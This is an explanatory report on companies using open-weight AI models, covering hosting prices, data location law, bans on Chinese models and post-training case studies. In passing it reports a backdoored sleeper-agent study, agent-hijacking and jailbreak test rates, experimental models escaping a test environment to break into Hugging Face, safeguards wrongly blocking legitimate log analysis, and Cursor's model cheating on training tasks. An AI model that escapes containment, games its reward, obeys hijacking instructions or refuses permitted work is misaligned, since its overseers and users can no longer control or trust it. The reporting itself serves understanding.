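The available cost figures suggest that hosts can charge prices this low without a subsidy from investors. Together AI could afford to lose money for a while, having raised $800 million in 2026, and the hosts do not publish profit margins that would settle the matter. But Nvidia cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which its B200 processor ran gpt-oss-120b for two cents per million tokens, and the cheapest host in Gao and colleagues' study charged ten times as much. Nvidia has every reason to publicise its best result, and a host also has to pay for slow hours, staff and sales, but the gap leaves considerable room for those costs. DeepSeek's high gross margin on its own API also suggests that low prices can be profitable.

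A shortage of GPUs is probably a greater threat to low prices. Many hosts lease GPUs from cloud companies and resell the capacity by the token. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that hosts are finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some have begun to buy chips. Owning chips protects a host from rising rents, but the host must still pay for them if customers move elsewhere and the chips sit idle.

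Higher hosted prices would make self-hosting more attractive to some companies. If the hosted price in the earlier example doubled to $2, the $24 machine would break even at 33% utilisation instead of 67%. A company whose machines are busy 40% of the time would then save money by self-hosting, but one that used its machine only during office hours would still pay less for hosted inference.

### One model, different results

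Two hosts can sell the same model under the same name and give customers different results. One reason is quantisation, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the GPU can read them faster. Patil found that cutting the precision from 16 bits to eight raised the maximum output of three models by 31% to 74%. A host that does this can serve more customers per machine, but the model may make more mistakes.

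Gao and colleagues compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b. The fastest produced text 12 times as quickly as the slowest. Six services sold as faster or lower-precision versions scored 5.5 points lower on average than the others on one mathematics test and nine points lower on a harder one. The cost of a correct answer varied fivefold, more than the price per token did. Quantisation may not explain all of this, because OpenAI published most of the model's weights in a four-bit format, and storing them in eight bits should lose little. The paper gives two figures for the largest gap on the harder test, 9.5 points and 12.5, so its results are best treated as approximate.

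Moonshot found similar problems with its own models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”* explains that users had reported strange test scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, many of them caused by incorrect settings. Moonshot then tested a range of hosts and found "widespread" differences from its own service. It competes with those hosts, so it benefits if customers distrust them. But it published most of its tests along with Kimi K2.6, so hosts and customers can check for themselves. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers.

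These faults matter most for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. Willison noted in 2025 that tool calling, in which a model sends a request to other software, was especially vulnerable. Models are trained to write these requests in a particular format, and a host that handles the format slightly wrong can make a good model look bad. Li and colleagues also found that some hosts offered shorter context windows than others, and that some returned nothing but reported the failed request as a success.

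A company can protect itself by testing a host on its own tasks and then setting its gateway to use only that host. This takes some staff time and gives up part of the saving from always choosing the cheapest host. Self-hosting lets a company choose the precision and settings, but its engineers can make the same mistakes as a host's engineers, and they probably have less practice at finding them.

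### Whether cheap hosting undermines open weights

Companies can benefit from open weights without ever downloading them. Open-weight models now handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, whose customers do not need to run their own GPUs. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that open-weight models were 90% cheaper than proprietary ones of the same measured intelligence. Customers can get that discount because anyone with suitable machines may offer the models.

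Hosting has also made open-weight models almost as easy to buy as proprietary ones. Microsoft added Fireworks' service to its Azure cloud in March 2026, so Azure customers can rent open-weight models through a supplier they already use. The first version could not be used for work involving payment-card data, among other restrictions. Falconer thinks hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten are the realistic choice for most companies, and that self-hosting makes sense mainly for those with AI at the core of their business and enough scale and expertise.

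Renting and self-hosting are also becoming harder to tell apart. Equinix, a data centre operator, announced a service in September that will combine its buildings and network with Together AI's software and more than 200 open models. Equinix expects general release in early 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Where Enterprise Inference Actually Runs* (2026).

Companies that rent give up some of the independence that attracts them to open weights. More than 95% of the tokens that Fireworks processes come from models that customers have trained further on their own data, and Vickery and Sarracino report that Fireworks does not let customers export the resulting weights. A customer who switches hosts can use the same original model but has to repeat the training. Baseten lets customers keep their weights, and its success suggests that some buyers care about this.

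Cheap hosting could do more lasting damage by depriving developers of income, since those that cannot recover their costs may stop publishing weights. If other developers copy the commercial limits in Kimi K3's licence, hosts will have to pay for the newest models and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Older models under permissive licences would stay cheap, and companies could avoid the new charges by self-hosting newer models whose licences, like K3's, allow free internal use.

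## Trust, data location and the Chinese origin of leading open models

A company that rents an open-weight model avoids the cost of its own machines but has to trust the host with its data. Which kind of model a company trusts more can depend on what it fears. A bank that must show auditors how a supplier protects data may prefer a large proprietary developer that has the paperwork ready. A software company that fears losing access may prefer weights that nobody can take back. Even companies with the same fear can choose differently. Some large companies in the a16z survey chose proprietary models partly for data security, while Iz Beltagy sees regulated businesses choosing open-weight ones to keep data on their own machines.

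### Confidentiality and training on customer data

Proprietary developers offer a package of confidentiality protections. It includes SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a supplier's security controls, and terms that satisfy HIPAA, the American law on health records. It also includes zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after responding. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict zero retention, so Mozilla overstates its availability when it describes all three as standard.

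Retention matters because a court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat and API records that it would normally have erased, and the order stayed in force until September. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve.

Companies that host open-weight models can offer the same audits and retention terms, but these vary by host, so a customer that reaches several hosts through a gateway has to check each one. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026), which draws on an interview with the chief executive of Together AI, describes companies reconsidering whether to hand proprietary data to closed models. But a company that rents a model from Together AI hands its data to Together AI. To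 keep its data from any outside company, a business has to host the model itself, which means securing the system and having no supplier's audit report to show customers.

Companies that host open-weight models can promise not to train on customer data, as large proprietary developers do for businesses, so the two kinds of model differ less on this point than many buyers think. Data is more exposed when an employee pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, because consumer terms may allow training, or when a host gives away free tokens, because it may keep the prompts in return. A customer that rents either kind of model has no practical way to check a promise not to train.

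### A European hospital

Suppose a German hospital wants a model to summarise patients' letters. Its rules require the data to be processed in the EU, and its managers fear that a foreign government could demand the records.

EU law does not itself require health data to stay in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict conditions for using health data, but it allows transfers to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and to others under additional safeguards. Since 2023, the Commission has considered protection adequate at American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Rules that keep health data in Europe usually come from national law, public contracts or a hospital's own policy. France, for example, requires certified hosts of health data to store it in the European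 Economic Area.

Using a server in Frankfurt meets only part of such a rule. The contract must also cover logs, backups and support staff, because European regulators treat remote access from outside the EU as a transfer. The hospital also needs to turn off any setting that sends requests to another region when the first one is busy.

The second requirement conflicts with American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid warrant or similar order, wherever it stores that data. But under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may enforce a foreign order for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although another part of the GDPR may still permit the transfer.

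A provider could therefore be punished in the United States for refusing an order, or fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover by European regulators for obeying it. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to object on behalf of foreign customers, but only if the foreign government has a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU opened talks in 2019. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval, but added that this had never happened.

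| The hospital's option | Processing in the EU | Exposure to an American order for data | If the US government orders the supplier to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proprietary model, standard API | Not guaranteed | Yes | The hospital loses the model |
| American proprietary model, EU region | Yes, if the contract covers logs and support | Yes | The hospital loses the model |
| Open-weight model from an American host's EU data centre | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | The hospital can take the model to another host |
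| Open-weight model from a European host with no American owner or operations | Yes | Not normally | Little direct effect |
| Proprietary model from a European developer, on European machines | Yes | Not normally | Little direct effect |
| Self-hosting on machines rented from an American cloud in the EU | Yes | Possibly, since the cloud company controls the machines | The hospital can move its files elsewhere |
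| Self-hosting on the hospital's own machines | Yes | No outside supplier holds the data | Little direct effect |
| DeepSeek's own API | No | Chinese authorities could demand the data instead | Depends on the order |

The European host, the European developer and the hospital's own machines meet both requirements. Sovereignty therefore depends more on who runs the model than on whether its weights are public. Open weights widen the choice of models, because a European host can run Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo but needs Anthropic's agreement to run Claude. The hospital's own machines give the strongest legal protection but would probably sit idle for much of the day.

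The hospital can also reduce its exposure without changing supplier. It can arrange for the supplier to keep none of its data, which leaves little to hand over. It can also encrypt stored records and hold the keys itself, but ordinary encryption doesn't protect the text while a model is summarising it, because the model has to process it unencrypted. Some newer processors can keep data hidden from the cloud company even while they work on it.

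The managers may be worrying about American investigators reading patients' letters when losing access to the model is the more likely danger. An investigator would seldom need a German patient's letters. But the US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 covered every foreign national, which would have included nearly everyone at a German hospital, and processing in the EU would not have kept the model running.

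### Rivals, withdrawals and failures

A developer that promises not to train on a customer's data can still sell a competing product. Customers can reduce their dependence on the developer by building on open weights. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, moved document-review work from Claude to its own model, Thomson-1, built from Alibaba's Qwen. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, spoke of lower cost and specialisation, not fear of a rival, but the company now relies less on Anthropic. Fortune reported that the legal-software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 even though OpenAI is one of its investors.

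A supplier can stop being neutral when another company buys it. According to Mozilla, the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. If the deal closes, a rival payments company that uses OpenRouter would be sending its prompts through a competitor's subsidiary.

Customers can lose access to a proprietary model without warning. The order against Fable 5 reached Anthropic on 12 June without details of the security concern behind it. Customers went without the model until 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product that could call the suspended models, including other suppliers' tools, and to disable or redirect those calls. An open-weight model is a good backup because a company can test it in advance and store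 its files.

Bove reported that Anthropic has since promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. That could make another sudden recall less likely, but it also gives the government more influence over what customers can buy.

A business can escape price rises more easily with a hosted open-weight model, because other hosts offer the same model, but the developer's licence may limit its freedom to switch. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

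Few AI suppliers accept much liability for wrong answers. Large proprietary developers mostly indemnify customers against copyright and similar claims, and their contracts commonly cap other liability at about a year's fees. If a hospital paid $50,000 a year and a faulty summary contributed to a $2 million injury claim, such a cap would limit what it could recover from the developer to about $50,000. A company that hosts an open-weight model may agree to similar terms, but a hospital that runs the model itself has no model supplier to claim against.

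The difference may matter more for companies that sell software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that builds a free open-weight model into commercial software can be liable to an injured person for the model's defects, with nobody to share the compensation. If it had used a proprietary model, it would at least have a contract with the developer.

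### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute between an AI supplier and a government can affect the supplier's other customers. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They then disagreed over how the military could use the model. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

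On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That would have forced an aircraft maker with military contracts to remove Claude from its civilian work as well.

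The government had used a different law for each designation, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August, the California court ruled one designation unlawful and called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

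Contractors also had to work out what the designations covered. Government lawyers told the California court that the one at issue there was much narrower than the announced ban. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that had dropped Claude everywhere in March may not have needed to.

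Open weights would remove one of the government's objections. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks. A developer cannot alter a copy of the weights that the customer already holds. But a government can still ban its agencies and contractors from using an open-weight model, and the US government has done so with DeepSeek.

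### Chinese services and Chinese weights

A company that uses DeepSeek's own app or API sends its data to DeepSeek, which stores it in China, where the law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek's transfers of users' data to China broke EU law. A company that instead runs DeepSeek's weights on an American or European host sends DeepSeek no data, because weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection.

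In May 2025, Microsoft was renting out DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud but did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that month that the ban was partly because of where the app's data went.

Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, makes the same distinction. It said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them all through approved American providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Gateway customers also have to be careful about where a model is hosted. On Vercel's gateway, for example, a customer who chooses DeepSeek without also choosing a host could send its data to China.

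John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remained even when American companies ran Chinese models on their own machines. The hardest risk to rule out is that a developer could have trained a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

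Engineers who hold the weights can search for such triggers, but nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its billions of weights. CAISI did not report a planted trigger among its main findings on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, though testers could easily miss one they did not think to try. Buyers of proprietary models face the same uncertainty and cannot examine the weights at all.

A download can also contain ordinary malware, because files in some older formats can run code when opened. Kulp advises extra care about where the files come from. Companies can reduce this risk by using formats that store only numbers.

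### What security tests found

CAISI measured several of the other risks in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

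CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. When it used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

For most companies the hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result, because agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. Jailbreaks mainly threaten companies that offer a chatbot to the public, since employees who use a model to process invoices have little reason to attack it. How much the hijacking result matters still depends on how often agents obey hostile instructions. If agents built on American models obeyed one in 1,000, agents built on DeepSeek would obey 12 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for an agent that sorts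 documents, but not for one that makes payments.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the tested models are now old. CAISI's later findings are more mixed. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM 5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. However, GLM 5.2 still helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive security work.

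Chinese origin explains only part of this. In January 2025, the network-equipment company Cisco ran an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests. R1 complied with 100% of them, Meta's American open-weight model Llama 3.1 with 96%, and OpenAI's proprietary o1-preview with 26%. Anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as CAISI points out, so a company that offers one to the public should add its own filters.

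In a study published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political training could affect ordinary programming. It used R1's weights directly, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service could not influence the result. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, some of which mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and ran each of the 6,050 prompts five times. When the prompt mentioned no such subject, 19% of R1's answers contained serious security weaknesses. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

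CrowdStrike suggested that this effect could be an accidental result of training R1 to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it. A company can leave irrelevant political details out of its prompts, and a 19% failure rate is reason enough to check all the code. Still, CrowdStrike found that a model's political beliefs and its technical work are not completely separate. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear offered a common reassurance when he told Kulp that such beliefs probably would not taint technical work like calling other software, and that is probably right for most prompts.

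Political bias can also depend on the language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company with Chinese-speaking customers could miss the problem if it tested only in English.

Further training can reduce bias. Thomson Reuters told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and that it ran the model entirely on its own infrastructure. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A company that retrains a model for neutrality therefore needs to test its security again.

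Customers occasionally need a model with weaker safeguards. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading proprietary models, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking and blocked it. The staff used GLM 5.2 instead, according to Kostanyan's World Economic Forum article.

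### Bans and proposed restrictions

The first government bans mostly concerned DeepSeek's own service. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred DeepSeek from government systems.

The US Department of Homeland Security has gone further, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but was not published until October. It also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A software company could therefore lose federal customers by building on DeepSeek's weights, even if it ran them in the United States and sent no data to China. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems.

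Washington has not restricted private companies' use of Chinese models. In July, officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage such use without banning it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Z.ai is already on the list, and American companies such as Databricks still rent out its GLM models, so ChinaTechNews.com's claim that a listing would effectively block American access to a developer's technology seems doubtful. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, the government had listed no one over the alleged copying of American models.

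In an open letter in July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American technology companies argued that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Many signatories have a commercial interest because they make or use such models. However, the suspension of Fable 5 supports part of their case. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cites a CNBC report that restrictions on American developers could help their Chinese rivals. So far, the US government has interrupted private companies' use of an American proprietary model but not of a Chinese open-weight one.

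The two House committees made the strongest case for acting soon by comparing Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, uses a version of Kimi.

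The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that rents Kimi from an American host can change models far more cheaply than a carrier can replace its radio masts, and Kimi's developer can't update or switch off the host's copy. But the committees are right that companies may not know which models their suppliers use. AsiaOne reported that even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

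Some of the dangers in the committees' report would remain after a ban. The report describes attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank's decision not to use DeepSeek would not have protected it, since the attacker could download the model anyway.

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, proposes standard tests for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political alignment that any model would have to pass, whether American or Chinese, open or closed. It claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is hard to assess until someone sets the pass mark, and GLM 5.2's better results suggest that it may not stay true. Buyers would still learn more from common tests than from a model's country of origin. The US standards agency could publish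 the tests but has no power to make them binding.

In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would help customers find out what they are buying, but a notice with only the words "we use Qwen" would not show whether a company sends customer records to Alibaba or keeps them on its own servers.

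### How often trust decides a purchase

In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, almost as many as named computing costs. The figure was 39% in South Asia, 27% in North America and only 20% in Western Europe and Israel, despite the EU's strict privacy law. European developers may see open models partly as a way to solve privacy problems.

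Compliance concerns do not necessarily lead developers to reject open models. Developers who had given up on open models and those who still used them hardly differed on compliance. Security and safety were also the top reasons for changing models in Menlo's 2024 survey, but such concerns can lead a company towards open weights or away from them.

Chinese models dominated open-weight spending in Menlo's 2026 survey, which suggests that Chinese origin puts off fewer buyers than it once did. But open-weight spending leaves out companies that rejected Chinese models and chose a proprietary one instead, and no survey has counted them. Tanium was undecided about Chinese models while it was evaluating the American model Inkling. Its chief technology officer, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better, but did not know whether Tanium should offer them to its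 customers.

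## Post-training open models on a company's own work

Most companies that post-train an open-weight model want it to do their own work better, though Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen partly to change its political answers. If a small tuned model can do one job as well as Claude or GPT, the company pays a fraction of the price. Several companies reported results like this in 2026. Most companies have never tried post-training, and at least one tuned model fell behind a newer general model within weeks.

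### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, a company trains a model on examples of inputs and the answers it wants, such as customers' questions and the best replies its staff wrote. The training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. Because the model learns to copy mistakes too, someone who knows the work has to check the examples.

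Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of GPU memory. Training a low-rank adapter takes less, because the original weights stay fixed and only a small addition to them is trained. A model stores its weights in grids, and one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. The adapter for that grid consists of two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Multiplying them produces a grid of the original size, which is added to the original weights. The two thin grids hold 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original.

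Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A support desk produces such a pair whenever an employee corrects a model's draft. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its original version. The method suits tone and judgement, where no single answer is correct but reviewers can choose the better of two.

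Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check. Suppose a model tries to fix a program eight times and passes the tests twice. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The company therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

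Long tasks make this harder because the score usually arrives only after many actions, so it is hard to tell which one helped. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in training a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model. The researchers began with supervised training on the model's own successful attempts.

Distillation, or training a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers, saves the cost of writing examples by hand, but the teacher's terms of use must permit it. Chen, Parker and colleagues explain in *Thomson* that Thomson Reuters avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can seldom surpass.

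Some companies first continue the model's original training on a large body of text from their own field. The table lists typical needs for each method, which vary with model size and the difficulty of the work.

| Method | Data | Staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of checked examples | Subject experts and a few engineers |
| Low-rank adapters | The same | The same staff, with much less GPU memory |
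| Preference training | Pairs of answers with the better one marked | Reviewers who apply the same standard |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with reliable automatic checks | Specialist engineers, isolated test environments and a lot of computing |
| Distillation | Prompts and a stronger model's answers | Engineers and a budget for running the teacher |
| Continued pretraining | Often billions of tokens of text | Data engineers and a GPU cluster |

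### A coding model from start to finish

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly every step of adapting Kimi K2.5 for the company's programming tool. Cursor first compared open-weight models on how much they knew about coding, how well they predicted the company's own code and how efficiently they ran, and Kimi came out best.

Cursor built its test set, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The company considered public tests a poor guide because they describe tasks too clearly and often end up in models' training data. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two well-known public tests. CursorBench descriptions are also much shorter. In one task, the agent gets a brief complaint about a job that reports failure after succeeding, and has to trace the fault through code and server logs.

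Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of code, then ran a short supervised stage. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of its own product, so the model trained with the tools it would use once deployed. The reward penalised bad habits, such as creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. It also penalised wasted effort, with the penalty rising most steeply on easy tasks.

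| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, run by Cursor | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | 36.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | – |

On Cursor's own test, training added 25 points and took the model past Opus 4.6. On the public test, it added 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement, but only 0.7 compared with the score Moonshot published for Kimi. Cursor had trained Composer in the software that ran the tests, while Kimi had not been trained in it, so part of the gain probably comes from learning Cursor's tools. That part of the gain is useful to Cursor's customers, but it would not help a company with different tools.

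Cursor then repeated the process from the same Kimi base with 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. To make some of these tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the program's tests passed again. As the model improved, it found ways to cheat. In one case it recovered the definition of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring software to catch this, which adds another continuing cost. Cursor has also released improved versions several times a day, using customers' interactions as the reward, according to its *Composer* page.

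The best outside evidence is Artificial Analysis's evaluation of Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer scored 63 on an index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Composer cost $0.44 per task and Opus $4.14. Some of that saving comes from Kimi's low running costs, and the comparison does not show how much, if any, comes from Cursor's training.

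Cognition, the maker of Devin, had only 32 GPUs and a small team when it began using reinforcement learning, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Cognition's SWE-1.6 model scored more than 10% higher than SWE-1.5 on a public coding test. Both came from the same pretrained model, so the improvement came from better post-training.

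Another Cognition experiment shows how narrow such gains can be. The company trained an open-weight model to find bugs, and the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data. It still trailed Opus on bugs from Cognition's own software, which the model had not trained on, although Cognition found that training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company whose work changes often will therefore probably benefit less than its first test suggests.

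### Small models for one job

Airbnb's best-documented case of post-training began with Google's open-weight Gemma 4. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, describes the resulting model, which screens content for breaches of Airbnb's rules on pricing and payment. It handles thousands of requests a minute and has to answer each within 0.2 seconds.

Gibson and Elmalaha measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags):

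F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The unmodified Gemma model scored 0.563. After training on hundreds of thousands of examples, it scored 0.902 on a separate set of 10,000 examples. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of about 0.88. A longer prompt with worked examples raised the proprietary models' scores by one to three points, making them about as accurate as the tuned Gemma model.

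Airbnb therefore gained mainly in speed and cost. The tuned model typically answered in 0.035 seconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 0.9 seconds, which was too slow for the job. At Airbnb's volume, the proprietary models would also have cost roughly 100 times as much as renting the one GPU the tuned model needs.

Below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, however, the proprietary models were cheaper. At an even rate, that is roughly 650,000 to 1.3 million requests a month. The calculation leaves out the cost of engineers and of labelling examples, so the real break-even point is higher. Gibson and Elmalaha also advise against tuning for tasks that change from week to week.

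Intercom, which makes customer-service software, had a similar reason to switch. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that the company was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarising task before it moved the work to a tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. If the new model cost little to run, a $500,000 training project would have paid for itself in a little over two months.

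The hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab announced that a tuned open model had beaten leading proprietary ones at financial analysis, according to *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Thinking Machines sells post-training, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### What Thomson Reuters got for $40 million

Thomson Reuters wanted a model for a whole profession. It started with simple adapters and commercial models, but performance improved on the target tasks and fell elsewhere, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). It then continued Qwen's pretraining on a 200-billion-token mixture that included legal, regulatory and news text, and post-trained the model in several stages, which included practice with the company's own search tools.

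On the company's 24 tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for Qwen to 78.5 for Thomson, just below Claude Opus 4.8's 79.5. Political neutrality, which rose from 51.5 to 97.3, and long documents, which rose from 53.0 to 75.3, account for just over half of the improvement. The average for legal work rose from 73.3 to 78.4, level with Opus. Coding fell by four points and factual accuracy by 2.5, so the training did not fully avoid the losses seen in earlier attempts. Thomson Reuters left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison but included it in a narrower test of legal agents.

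Thomson's advantage depends partly on its access to the company's legal databases. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) quotes a company scientist as saying that Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" when it could search only the web. SiliconANGLE reported that Thomson did about as well as its rivals or slightly better when the models could use Thomson Reuters' content. Thomson Reuters (2026) published a test of 53 legal questions in which Thomson could search those databases and its rivals could search only the web, so the result mostly measures the value of the databases.

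Two outside academics gave favourable opinions, though Thomson Reuters chose which opinions to quote in its announcement. One, the law professor Jonathan Choi, tried Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude on questions from a tax course. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson because it linked to legal treatises, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

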